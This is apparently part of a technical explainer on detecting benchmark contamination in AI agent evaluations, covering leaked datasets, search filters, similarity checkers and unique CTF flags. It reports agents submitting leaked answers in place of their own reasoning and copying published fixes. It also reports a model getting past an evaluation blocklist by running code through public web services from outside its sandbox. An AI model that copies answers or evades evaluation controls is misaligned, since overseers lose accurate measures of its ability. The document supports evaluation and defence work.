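The developers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to their datasets on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some of these users had removed the canary string, a marker that developers add so that AI companies can filter the dataset out of their training data. In one run, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, compared it with the answer in one of these copies, and submitted the copied answer instead.

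Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that these agents' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The contamination rate therefore depends on the search tool as well as the model, and an agent with a low rate on Hugging Face may still have found leaked answers elsewhere.

### Blocking the site on the same questions

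An address match shows that the agent retrieved a page from a copy of the dataset, but not that the page changed its answer. Han and colleagues first compared accuracy on contaminated and clean questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored more than 10 points higher on the contaminated questions, and Sonar Deep Research about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions and sometimes slightly worse.

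The two groups may differ in difficulty, as in the Qwen team's comparison of training runs. An agent may search longer on hard questions and so come across more copies of the dataset. Questions with distinctive wording may also be easier both to find and to answer.

The researchers therefore ran the contaminated questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percent. On GPQA, the rerun showed that Sonar Deep Research had benefited from the leaked answers, though the comparison between groups had not shown this. This could happen if the contaminated GPQA questions were harder than average and the leaked answers offset the added difficulty.

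The rerun also avoids the bias of repeating only the tasks an agent has passed. Han and colleagues chose questions by the addresses the agent had retrieved, whether or not it had answered correctly, so chance gains and losses should roughly cancel out. But blocking the whole site may have removed some legitimate pages, which would exaggerate the effect of the leak. The agent could also still find the same answers on other sites, which would make the effect look smaller.

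The effect on the whole score is the share of contaminated questions multiplied by the drop on those questions. Han and colleagues do not say whether the 15 percent is a relative change or a difference in percentage points, but they label the plotted results "accuracy difference", which suggests points. For Humanity's Last Exam, the calculation is then

0.034 × 15 points ≈ 0.5 points.

For Sonar Pro, half a point would be about 13 extra correct answers out of 2,500. This estimate treats the 15 percent drop as 15 percentage points. If the drop were relative, the effect would be smaller. For example, a fall from 40 to 34 percent is a relative drop of 15 percent but only 6 points, and would change the whole score by 0.2 points. The half-point estimate is also rough, because the 15 percent figure summarizes several agents and benchmarks.

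Half a point can still change a ranking, because several neighbouring entries on Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* were only 0.1 or 0.2 points apart in July 2026. The estimate comes from agents Perplexity offered in mid-2025 and covers leaks from one website, so it may be too low for newer agents that search longer and use other sources.

### What the search filters isolate

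Han and colleagues chose Perplexity's agents mainly because the service lets customers choose which sites and publication dates an agent may search. They ran each benchmark with the default settings and under four restrictions.

| Condition | What the agent could search | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Nothing | Everything that search contributes, legitimate or leaked |
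| Blocked site | Everything except Hugging Face | The contribution of Hugging Face |
| Only that site | Only Hugging Face | How far Hugging Face alone can raise the score |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | The contribution of later pages, including copies of the benchmark |

The default run is the baseline for the first, second and fourth conditions. The third is most informative when compared with no search, because it adds a single site to what the model can do alone.

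With search, Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam roughly tripled, and its score on SimpleQA more than doubled. Scores on GPQA hardly changed under any condition, so the models could apparently answer most of those questions without help.

Blocking Hugging Face lowered the scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA only modestly, as expected given how few questions were affected. Han and colleagues conclude that much of the useful evidence, and so potentially much of the contamination, came from other sites. But the gap between the default and no-search scores sets only an upper limit on the inflation from leaked evidence, because it also includes the benefit of reading legitimate articles.

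The date cutoff better indicates leaks elsewhere, because a copy of a benchmark can't appear before the benchmark does, and the questions don't require later knowledge. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were consistently lower with the cutoff than in the default run, especially for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. That exam was only a few months old at the time, so new research is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

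Errors in the date filter may explain part of this result. Perplexity dates pages by their metadata, which is sometimes missing, so the filter could let a recent copy through or exclude an old, legitimate article. Scores with the cutoff were still far higher than those with no search or with Hugging Face alone, which suggests that much of the benefit of search came from pages older than the benchmark.

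### What address matching misses

Address matching takes little compute, and it works even when a company reveals only which pages its agent visited. But an address gives little information about what is on the page. Someone can post a test question on a forum, in a set of flashcards or on a homework site without mentioning the benchmark, and many exam questions were on such sites before anyone collected them into a benchmark. The detector Han and colleagues used misses all of these pages because it only recognizes Hugging Face.

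The published code looks for the letters "hle" in Hugging Face addresses, so it can also miss copies of the HLE benchmark that users have given unrelated names. The search is case-sensitive, so it would overlook an address containing "HLE" unless another step had already converted it to lower case. It would also wrongly flag a dataset with "athlete" in its address, because that word contains "hle".

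Even a correct match may be harmless, because the page may lack the particular question or its answer. Han and colleagues recommend also searching the retrieved text for the exact wording of test questions. This requires a saved copy of the page as the agent saw it. An auditor who has only the address must download the page later, when its owner may have changed or removed it. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or restricted, and they warn that this may make their study harder to reproduce.

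### Three levels of leakage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the retrieved text as well as the addresses. (Their paper is separate from *The Verification Horizon*, whose first two authors have the same surnames.) They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose searches, opened pages and reasoning are visible. They gave it 6,803 questions from six benchmarks, most of them medical.

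They distinguish three levels of leakage and use a different detector for each.

**Benchmark metadata leakage** occurs when a search returns a web address associated with the benchmark or with exam questions in general. The detector compares each address with a list of patterns that includes Hugging Face, GitHub, study sites such as Quizlet and Course Hero, and the names of the benchmarks. The list also includes common words such as "question", "quiz" and "test".

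**Question-context leakage** means that a page contains the question, or very specific text from its source, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest unbroken run of characters that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question:

overlap = length of longest common substring / length of question.

A page that reproduces the whole question scores 1. Small edits can lower the score a lot because the matching text has to be unbroken. Changing one word in the middle of a question cuts the overlap to about one half, even though a reader would immediately recognize the question.

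**Explicit answer leakage** means that a page contains both the question and the correct answer. The detector, a language model called DeepSeek V4 Pro, receives the question, the correct answer and the retrieved text. Its instructions require the page to reproduce long passages of the question word for word and pair them with the answer. A similar case with a patient of a different age does not count, nor does a clinical guideline from which the agent could work out the answer.

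The number of affected questions depends heavily on the level.

| Benchmark | Questions | Suspicious address | Answer retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5% | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 29.8% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9% | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48.3% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6% | 0.9% |

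MedMCQA had the most leakage. The agent retrieved the answers to 507 of its 2,089 questions, almost a quarter. The questions come from entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India, which exam-preparation sites reproduce widely.

On MedXpertQA, by contrast, the address patterns flagged 994 questions, but the judge found a retrieved answer for only 23 of them. An agent can search for a patient's symptoms and get a flashcard site among the results without asking for one, so Wang and colleagues read too much into a suspicious address when they treat it as a sign that the agent is looking for the benchmark instead of solving the problem. The broad patterns are more useful for choosing which runs to examine. After a suspicious address appeared, the agent was more likely to go on to find a full answer than the question alone.

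The counts of retrieved answers may still be too low. Wang and colleagues count leaked answers only among questions with a suspicious web address, and they acknowledge that their list of such addresses leaves out some sites with benchmark questions.

### How reliable the answer judge is

To check the judge, people labelled some of the retrieved pages. On MedQA, they reviewed only the cases the judge had flagged, and about 95 percent of those flags were correct, which is the judge's precision. Its recall, the share of real leaks it catches, is unknown for MedQA because nobody checked the pages it had passed as clean.

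On Medbullets, people labelled the first 160 questions without relying on the judge's flags and found that the judge had a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 83.3 percent. These figures rest on very few cases. The judge flagged only ten steps in the whole benchmark, so a recall of 83.3 percent means it caught either 5 of 6 leaks or 10 of 12. Even with 10 of 12, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 98 percent.

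The judge's flags are therefore fairly trustworthy, but it is uncertain how many leaks it misses. Its strict instructions probably help keep false flags rare, but they also make it likely to miss a page that contains a lightly reworded question and the correct answer. Such a page could help an agent as much as an exact copy.

### How much the leaks inflated scores

Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.83 percent) and its accuracy on those without a suspicious address (20.78 percent). It therefore compares different sets of questions, the same weakness as in Han and colleagues' first comparison. Wang and colleagues say they assume the groups are about equally difficult.

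The 4-point difference cannot all come from leaked answers. The agent retrieved the answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, so those answers added at most 2 points to its score. The agent correctly answered 21 of the 72 questions with a suspicious address and 16 of the 77 without one. With groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The same subtraction gives an implausible result for MedMCQA, where leaked answers were most common. The agent scored 87.34 percent on the whole benchmark and 90.24 percent on the questions without a suspicious address, which would mean contamination lowered its score by almost 3 points. More likely, the agent searched more on difficult questions and so came across more suspicious addresses.

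Wang and colleagues say that this result contrasts with what Han and colleagues concluded from address matching. But Wang and colleagues used much broader address patterns, and a comparison between groups does not contradict Han and colleagues' strongest evidence, which is that accuracy dropped when they blocked the source.

Counting only the questions with leaked answers gives a more sensible estimate for MedMCQA. The agent answered about 95 percent of these correctly and about 85 percent of the others. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaks raised the score by

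0.243 × 10 points ≈ 2.4 points.

The estimate depends on how the agent would have scored on those questions without the leaked answers. With search switched off, it scored 72.5 percent on the whole benchmark. If it would have scored the same on the leaked questions, the leaks inflated its score by about 5.4 points. Rerunning the 507 questions with the leaking pages blocked would show which estimate is closer.

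### What happens after the answer appears

Wang and colleagues also tracked the agent's answer to each question from one step to the next, so they could compare the same questions before and after the leak. On MedMCQA, the agent had the correct answer in 19 percent of cases at the step when it retrieved a page with the answer, and in 79 percent one step later. On MedQA, the figure rose from 8 to 90 percent.

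These jumps are much larger than the score inflation. Much of the jump may come from the agent ending its search and giving an answer, because Wang and colleagues count a step as wrong if the agent has not yet answered, and an agent in the middle of a search often hasn't. With search switched off, the same agent answered 89 percent of MedQA questions correctly, so the 8 percent before the leak is a poor measure of what it could have done alone.

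The transcripts show the agent relying on what it finds. In one MedQA run, it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the answer, abandoned its earlier reasoning and adopted the page's answer. The agent didn't always copy answers correctly. Some websites list the answer options in a different order, which could mislead the agent until it had reasoned for another step or two. On MedXpertQA, it retrieved the answers to 23 questions and still got 6 of them wrong.

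The researchers also compared runs with and without a leak at the same point in the search. They used a Cox model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here the model estimates the chance that the agent reaches its first correct answer at a given step:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃).

The baseline h₀(t) is the chance at step t without any leak. Each x changes from 0 to 1 once its kind of leakage has occurred, and the hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which that kind of leakage multiplies the chance.

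On MedMCQA, retrieving an explicit answer multiplied the chance by 2.27 (95 percent confidence interval 2.03 to 2.53). The largest ratio, 8.92, was for questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but it is based on five leaks and its interval runs from about 2.5 to 32. For suspicious addresses alone, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks. The model accounts for how long the agent has been searching but not for how difficult each question is, so a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that the addresses harmed the agent.

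### Many leaks can have little effect

Wang and colleagues also gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents. These agents reveal less of their search process, so the researchers matched the questions against the pages the agents had visited and checked by hand whether the answers were there.

Gemini Deep Research visited a page with the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions, but it scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without. Even if the leaks explain the whole difference, it could have answered about 58 of those 60 questions without them. The leakage rate overstates the score inflation even more here than in the coding evaluations.

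Step Deep Research visited such pages for 9 percent of the questions, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Valyu searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, so it rarely visits study sites. The researchers also tested Valyu on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles, and found leaks for most questions. They give the rate as 78 percent in one place and 65 of 100 questions in another.

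The PubMedQA articles are older than the benchmark, so they do not derive from it and fall outside Han and colleagues' definition of contamination. A doctor with the same question could also have found them. But if the benchmark is meant to test reasoning about medical evidence, an article that states the conclusion makes the question too easy. Evaluators need to decide before the test whether a question's original source counts as a leak.

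### Blocklists and transcript review

Evaluators also use URL patterns to block an agent from known leaks. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam in February 2026, it used a blocklist of 27 patterns that covered Hugging Face, study sites, research papers, a forum thread and several blog posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed every transcript for answers from sources that discussed the exam, and people checked the runs it flagged. An improved detector later found three cases that this process had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent.

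By September, the list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was much longer and now included web archives, code-search sites and a translation service. These can display a blocked page under a different address, so blocking only the original sites is not enough.

Anthropic also restricted the agent's page-opening tool to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in search results. In internal tests, a model with an unrestricted tool had been able to run its own code through public web services, which let it make arbitrary web requests from outside the sandbox. A blocklist that checks only the address the agent enters can't control what such a service then downloads.

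Under these restrictions, Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 percent with tools and 60.9 percent without tools. The difference also includes the effects of legitimate research and code use. If these did not lower the score, any remaining leaks added at most about 4 points. The effect of leaks is harder to bound when search triples the score, as it did for Sonar Deep Research.

Developers don't always say whether they filtered the search results. Zoom, which lists its own agent on its leaderboard, adds a badge when a developer mentions some form of filtering. In July 2026, 29 of the 39 agents with scores on the full exam had one. Zoom cautions that an agent without a badge may still have used a filter, and that blocking only Hugging Face is insufficient. Han and colleagues recommend that developers document their filters and their checks for contamination. They also recommend releasing complete transcripts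 for open-source agents so that others can look for leaks, and suggest abstracts of the transcripts for proprietary agents to keep implementation details private. Complete transcripts can contain the questions and answers, so publishing them where search engines can find them gives agents another source to copy from.

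## Comparing submissions with published solutions

A transcript or a log of retrieved pages may be incomplete, but an evaluator always has the agent's submission. On coding tasks, the evaluator can compare the submission with published solutions. Universities and programming contests have looked for copied code this way for decades, and evaluators of AI agents have adopted their tools.

An exact copy of a whole file is easy to find. The tools are built for harder cases, where someone has copied only part of a program, rearranged the code or renamed the variables.

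### Fingerprinting with winnowing

MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity) is a widely used service for detecting plagiarism in programming assignments. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), explain its method, which has three steps:

1. Normalize the text by removing details that shouldn't distinguish a copy from its original. In prose these include spaces and capital letters. In code, one symbol can replace every variable name.
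2. Take every run of k consecutive characters (a k-gram) and compute its hash, a number that is always the same for the same text and almost always different for different texts.
3. Slide a window along the list of hashes, w at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. The hashes kept are the document's fingerprints.

Two documents that share a fingerprint almost certainly share a k-gram.

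Without the last step, the index would hold every hash and be much larger than the documents. Simpler ways of thinning the list don't work as well. If the program keeps every tenth hash, one extra character at the start of a copy shifts all the positions, and the fingerprints no longer match. Keeping only the hashes divisible by some number avoids that problem but can leave long gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues kept the hashes divisible by 50 on half a million web pages, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters had no fingerprint, so a copy of any part of it would have gone unnoticed.

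Winnowing always catches a shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters. A passage of exactly that length contains w k-grams, whose hashes fill one window. The copy contains the same hashes in the same order, so winnowing selects the same smallest hash from both, whatever text surrounds the passage.

For a small example, let k = 3 and w = 3, so that any shared passage of five characters must produce a match. The phrases "red planet" and "a plane up" share the five letters "plane". With invented hash values, winnowing gives:

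| Normalized text | Hashes of its 3-grams | Smallest in each window | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| redplanet | 62, 35, 20, 41, 12, 67, 8 | 20, 20, 12, 12, 8 | 20, 12, 8 |
| aplaneup | 9, 41, 12, 67, 53, 30 | 9, 12, 12, 30 | 9, 12, 30 |

The 3-grams of "plane" have the hashes 41, 12 and 67. Both texts contain this window of three hashes, so both keep the smallest, 12, which is the hash of "lan". If the texts had shared only "lane", every window would have included at least one hash that depended on letters outside the shared text. One of the texts could then have kept a smaller hash instead of 12, and the match might have been lost.

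Settings used in practice are much larger. For web pages, Schleimer and colleagues used k = 50 and w = 100, which guarantees a match for any shared passage of at least 149 characters. On random data, winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, or about 2 percent at this setting.

The value of k also determines how many coincidental matches the tool ignores, because it can't match anything shorter than k characters. Schleimer and colleagues report from informal tests with MOSS that each type of document has a value of k at which most matches are real copying, but that many matches are obviously false when k is slightly smaller.

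### Matching program structure with JPlag

JPlag, another tool for programming courses, compares the structure of programs. *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, 2002) describes how JPlag first translates each program into a sequence of tokens, which stand for elements such as the start of a loop or a function call. The lines `int count = 0;` and `int total = 5;` both become "variable definition, assignment". Renaming every variable in a copied program, or rewriting its comments or layout, therefore leaves the token sequence unchanged.

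JPlag then finds the longest run of tokens that appears in both programs and marks it in each, so that no later match can use those tokens again. It repeats this with the unmarked tokens until no shared run of at least nine is left. The similarity is the share of all tokens that the matches cover:

similarity = 2 × matched tokens / (tokens in A + tokens in B).

If a program of 200 tokens and one of 300 have 150 matching tokens, their similarity is (2 × 150)/(200 + 300), or 60 percent. Reordering the functions hardly helps a plagiarist, because a run of tokens can match anywhere in the other program.

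Prechelt and colleagues tested JPlag on four sets of student programs, flagging every pair above 50 percent similarity. It made no mistakes on the three sets of longer programs, which averaged 118 to 263 lines. The programs in the fourth set averaged only 43 lines, and the task left little room for variety. JPlag flagged 11 pairs there, 7 of them wrongly, and missed 2 of the 6 pairs that the researchers had classed as plagiarism. The researchers were unsure about those six, because the programs were too short to tell whether the students had copied.

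In another test of JPlag, volunteers disguised copied programs, and most spent between 7 and 40 minutes on it. JPlag still caught 92 percent of the plagiarized pairs among the long programs and 73 percent among the short ones.

### What contests and courses do with a match

Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the official MOSS page, warns that the program can't determine why two pieces of code are alike, so a person has to look at the matches and decide. Many organizers work this way. HackerRank, which hosts programming tests, runs MOSS on all of them by default and shows flagged cases in the candidate's report for review, according to its *Plagiarism Detection Using MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity)*. The *plagiarism check* documentation for Artemis, a course platform at the Technical University of Munich, describes a histogram of similarity scores that helps staff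 adjust the settings. Tutors then review the flagged pairs and make a first decision.

If the tools did not exclude the starter code that an instructor gives to everyone, reviewers would waste much of their time on it. MOSS fingerprints the starter code separately and discards any match with it. According to a guide for course staff at the University of Waterloo, MOSS also stops flagging code that enough students have submitted, on the assumption that the instructor supplied it. The guide calls this check imperfect and recommends giving MOSS the starter code anyway.

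The contest site Codeforces automatically notifies contestants when their solution "significantly coincides" with someone else's. *It's just a coincidence* (Schi2oid, 2023) reproduces one of these notices. According to the notice, a match violates the rules even if the contestant leaked the code by accident, for example by leaving it public on a code-running website. Contestants can appeal if they have conclusive evidence that both solutions drew on a common source published before the contest. This follows from a rule, announced by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, that contestants may use other people's code if it was public before the round began.

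Very short solutions are a problem for any such system. In *The problem with "one line solve" problems*, the contestant cos-tel-bi-ju (2025) reports being disqualified and losing rating points over a nearly identical answer to a problem with only one straightforward solution. This is only the contestant's account, but JPlag's false flags on 43-line programs show that such coincidences happen. JPlag's nine-token minimum removes short accidental matches within long programs, but it doesn't help when the whole program is short and everyone writes it the same way. A reviewer therefore has to give such matches little weight.

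### Adapting the comparison to agents

Evaluators need to compare an agent's work with published solutions, whereas contest organizers mainly compare contestants with each other. For a bug-fixing task, the obvious published solution to use is the reference fix. For a machine-learning competition, it is the code that past competitors have made public. For a capture-the-flag challenge, evaluators can compare the agent's attack script with the code in write-ups, but comparing the flags would be pointless because an honest solution produces the same flag.

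Codeforces lets contestants use code that was public before the round. Evaluators have to reverse this exception when an agent works on an old task, because a solution that was public before the run is what they are worried the agent will look up.

Starter code matters even more here than in a programming course. A bug-fixing agent may receive thousands of lines and change only a few, so its finished files would closely resemble the developers' even if its fix were different. Evaluators should therefore compare only the changes and treat the original repository as starter code. They should also turn off any filter that ignores widely shared code, such as the one the Waterloo guide describes. If many runs copy the same published fix, the filter could treat it as starter code and ignore it.

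Small fixes can be shorter than a tool's minimum match length. If the minimum is 23 tokens, a 20-token fix can't produce a match even when it is an exact copy. Evaluators can lower the minimum, but then they will get more coincidental matches.

Normalization also removes some of the best evidence. JPlag, for example, ignores comments. In the run that Mohl and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied a Django fix along with its explanatory comments, which an independent programmer would be very unlikely to word identically. A sensible procedure is to find candidates with a normalized comparison and then judge them on the original text, including comments, odd names and unnecessary changes.

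### Checks against public Kaggle solutions

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) set an early precedent for checking agents this way in *MLE-bench*, an OpenAI benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions. Kaggle hosts machine-learning contests, and many competitors publish their code there as notebooks. The prompt told agents not to view other people's solutions. The researchers compared each medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks from the same competition and set 60 percent similarity as the threshold for human review. They found no plagiarism. No submission exceeded the threshold for GPT-4o or o1-preview, the two models whose scores they plotted.

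They used Dolos, a tool that Ghent University hosts for programming courses. Dolos combines the two ideas above by converting code into tokens, as JPlag does, and then fingerprinting runs of 23 tokens. *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos* (2024) mentions that other researchers had already used it to compare copyrighted code with the output of language models.

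Its standard score can be low even when an agent's entire script is copied from a published notebook. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, explain that the score divides the shared material by all the material in the two files together. If an agent's 300-token script is an exact copy of part of a 3,000-token notebook, the score is only about 10 percent. A completely copied file could reach MLE-bench's 60 percent threshold only if it was at least about 60 percent as long as the notebook. MLE-bench's clean result is therefore good evidence against wholesale copying of notebooks, but much weaker evidence against copying parts of them.

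Brilliantov and colleagues replaced this score with containment, the share of the smaller file's tokens that also appear in the larger one. In the example above, containment would be 100 percent. They used it in October 2026 to check Malena, their own machine-learning agent, against 1,350 public solutions to 30 MLE-bench competitions. They compared every saved version of the agent's code with every public solution, for a total of 924,750 pairs.

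They also compared the human solutions with each other to find out how much similarity to expect without copying. They flagged an agent's program only if its containment and its longest matching run were both above the 95th percentile for human pairs. No pair met both conditions.

| Containment | Human and human | Agent and human |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 95th percentile | 14.3% | 1.3% |
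| 99th percentile | 45.3% | 2.0% |

Most of these pairs come from two different competitions, which keeps the typical similarity low and makes the test stricter, because the containment threshold was only 14.3 percent. The high figure for the top 1 percent of human pairs may reflect people building on each other's public notebooks, although Brilliantov and colleagues describe the solutions as independently written.

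A second check compared code without matching tokens. A language model converted sections of code into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the sections are similar in content. This can pick up some rewritten code that fingerprints miss. At the median, the agent's code was about as similar to human solutions from the same competition as those solutions were to each other. Among the most similar 1 percent, where copies should appear, the agent's code was less similar to human solutions than they were to each other.

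Neither study rules out the possibility that an agent borrowed an idea from a published solution. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of high-level strategies is difficult to detect. Competition winners often describe their approach in a discussion post, and an agent that reads one can write its own code for the same approach.

### Lookup, memory or one natural fix

A submission may closely match a published solution because the agent looked it up, because the agent remembered it from training, or because the bug has only one natural fix.

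Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested what models know about SWE-bench Verified by giving them only the text of an issue and the name of the project, and asking which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 was correct for 76 percent of the issues. On popular projects outside the benchmark, the paper's text gives a maximum accuracy of 53 percent, but its chart shows 55 percent for o3 and 56 percent for Claude 4 Opus.

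The gap of about 20 points might exist because the other projects are harder to navigate. A closer comparison uses mostly newer issues from the same projects as the benchmark, and o3 was correct on only 59 percent of those. Some issues mention the file by name, but the pattern was similar without them, with o3 scoring 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 50 percent on the newer issues.

Naming the right file doesn't show that a model remembers the fix. In a more direct test, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that the reference fix changed and asked the models to write them. They measured the share of five-token sequences in each model's version that also appeared in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2 percent on the newer issues and 13.9 percent on the outside projects. Any two correct versions of a function share some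 code, but that alone doesn't explain why the overlap was so much higher on SWE-bench Verified.

Liang and colleagues also showed the models only the code that comes just before a fix and asked them to continue. In 31.6 percent of the tasks, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one of the changed passages exactly. Some of these matches were probably short, predictable passages. The test was run only on SWE-bench Verified, so the rate can't be compared with one for less familiar code.

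None of these models could search the web or open the repository, so they can't have looked up the matching code. If the same code had appeared in a run with internet access, a similarity checker would have flagged it as a likely copy.

The newest models in the study date from May 2025, so its percentages may not apply to current models. There is no reason to assume the problem has become smaller. The exact-match rate rose from 12.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6 percent for Claude 4 Opus, though it stayed between 17 and 19 percent for the GPT models. An evaluator has to repeat the test on a current model to know how much it remembers.

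These alternatives can account for most near-copies, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 tasks, looks up the solution in 50 of them and produces a near-copy in 45 of those. If the fixes are so short that 20 percent of the other 950 passes also match the published version by chance, there will be 190 near-copies without lookup, and only 19 percent of all near-copies will come from lookup. With longer fixes that match by chance only 1 percent of the time, that share rises to 83 percent. But if the agent also reproduces the published fix from memory in 100 of the 950, the share falls to 29 percent.

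Longer and more distinctive matches make coincidence less likely, but they don't help to separate lookup from memory. A model can remember a strange comment just as it can copy one. The evaluator therefore needs other evidence:

| Explanation | Transcript | Rerun without access to the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | The agent opens the solution before writing the code | The code usually becomes less similar |
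| Memory | The code appears without a source, sometimes with little investigation | The code stays similar |
| One natural fix | The agent finds the cause and then writes the obvious change | The code stays similar, and people and other models write it too |

Evaluators have to repeat the rerun several times, because an agent rarely writes exactly the same code twice. Even if a rerun produces the same fix, the agent may still have looked it up in the original run.

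To tell whether a model remembered a published fix or arrived at the same code independently, evaluators can test a model whose training ended before the fix became public. If that model writes the same code without access to the solution, it can't be remembering the fix.

### Rewritten solutions

A low similarity score is weak evidence that an agent didn't use a published solution. Renaming variables won't hide copying from Dolos or JPlag, but small structural changes can. Dolos fingerprints runs of 23 tokens, so if an agent changes at least one token in every 23, for example by adding redundant statements, no complete run will match. Changing one token in every nine has the same effect in JPlag.

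JPlag did well against people who disguised programs by hand and soon stopped, but a language model can restructure a whole program in seconds. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025), which draws on seven semesters of teaching at Purdue University, reports that simple rewriting or AI-generated code can defeat similarity checkers. Interviewing students about their code works better but takes a lot of staff time. Interviews would probably work less well on agents, because a language model can usually explain a program it has copied, while a student often can't.

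Universities can forbid students from submitting rewritten copies of code even when they can't detect them. *Rule 4* at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, counts code as copied even if a student has changed its appearance but kept its content. An evaluator could adopt the same rule for agents but would still need a way to detect violations.

An agent may also rewrite a solution just to fit the code it is working on, without trying to hide anything. On security tasks there may be nothing to rewrite. In the run that Kouremetis and colleagues describe, Sonnet 4.6 learned from a write-up that a doubled slash would get past the block on an address. The extra slash might have been all that its attack shared with the published one, and no similarity checker would flag that.

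## Unique flags, changed flags and planted answers

Similarity checks can't reveal copied flags if every honest solver submits the same one, so some competition organizers give each team a different flag. If a team submits another team's flag, somebody has probably shared it. Evaluators of AI agents can adapt this by changing a flag that has already appeared in a write-up, or by planting an answer and recording whether the agent uses it.

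### How picoCTF detected shared flags

picoCTF is an online competition that students at Carnegie Mellon University created for middle and high schools. Burket, Chapman and colleagues, in *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions*, describe how the 2014 competition varied the flags for 10 of its 66 challenges. For each of the ten, the organizers wrote a template and a program that filled it in. In one of the easiest, the program added a random flag to a fixed message and encrypted the result by shifting every letter a random number of places in the alphabet.

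The organizers generated 100 versions of each challenge in advance and assigned them to teams at random. With 3,185 teams, about 32 teams had each version, so the organizers could not trace a single leaked flag to one team. They usually could if the same team leaked flags from two challenges, because there were 10,000 possible pairs of versions. They used this to find players who had posted solutions publicly and ask them to take the posts down.

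Over 12 days, teams submitted 127,412 flags to the ten challenges. Of these, 1,081 (0.84 percent) were wrong for the team that submitted them but correct for another version. Many were repeated attempts, and counting each team once per challenge leaves 530 cases from 460 teams, or 14 percent of all teams. The method misses a copied flag when both teams have the same version, but with 100 versions this is rare.

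Burket and colleagues traced about three quarters of the cases, mostly to another team at the same school. Others came from public leaks. Five days into the competition, a player posted a video that revealed the flag "flag_2238" for the Javascrypt challenge, and wrong submissions of that flag rose sharply. On a harder challenge, Repeated XOR, 47 of the 56 cases used a flag that somebody had posted on Stack Overflow.

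In 68 percent of all cases, the team later solved its own version of the challenge, but only 13 percent of the teams that submitted the Stack Overflow flag did so. As with agents, the share of copiers who could have solved a challenge on their own depends heavily on the challenge.

### When a match could be a coincidence

The number of cases varied greatly between challenges, partly because some flags were easier to pass on than others.

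| Challenge | Form of the flag | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| No Comment | 40 random-looking characters | 3 |
| Javascrypt | Short, such as "flag_2238" | 124 |
| Substitution | Name of a Disney song | 165 |

Some of the Substitution cases may be lucky guesses rather than sharing. A team that knew the answers were Disney songs could have guessed a famous one and submitted another version's flag by chance. Teams that decrypted the title saw it without spaces, but the suspicious submissions were four times as likely as others to contain spaces at first. Burket and colleagues take this as a sign that students passed the titles on by word of mouth, though guessing could also explain it.

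If there are N equally likely flags, k of them would count as evidence of copying, and someone makes g guesses, then

chance of an accidental match ≤ g × k / N.

*Preventing Cheating in Hands-on Lab Assignments* (Vykopal, Švábenský et al., 2022) describes a university security course in which 207 students did homework with eight answers, five of them different for each student. One of those five was a network port. One student submitted 16278, which was wrong, and 90 seconds later another student submitted the same number, which was their correct answer. The first student claimed to have typed a random number, but a random pick from the possible ports had a 1 in 63,500 chance of matching that classmate's.

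Another answer in the same homework was a number between 1300 and 2000. With about 180 students, a random guess in that range would match some other student's answer more than one time in five, so a match would mean very little.

Even an unlikely match does not prove cheating. Vykopal and colleagues found three matches and dismissed one as a coincidence because the shared answer was "asd", three neighbouring keys that people often type as a test. In another, two students said one had borrowed the other's laptop, which still held the owner's version of the homework.

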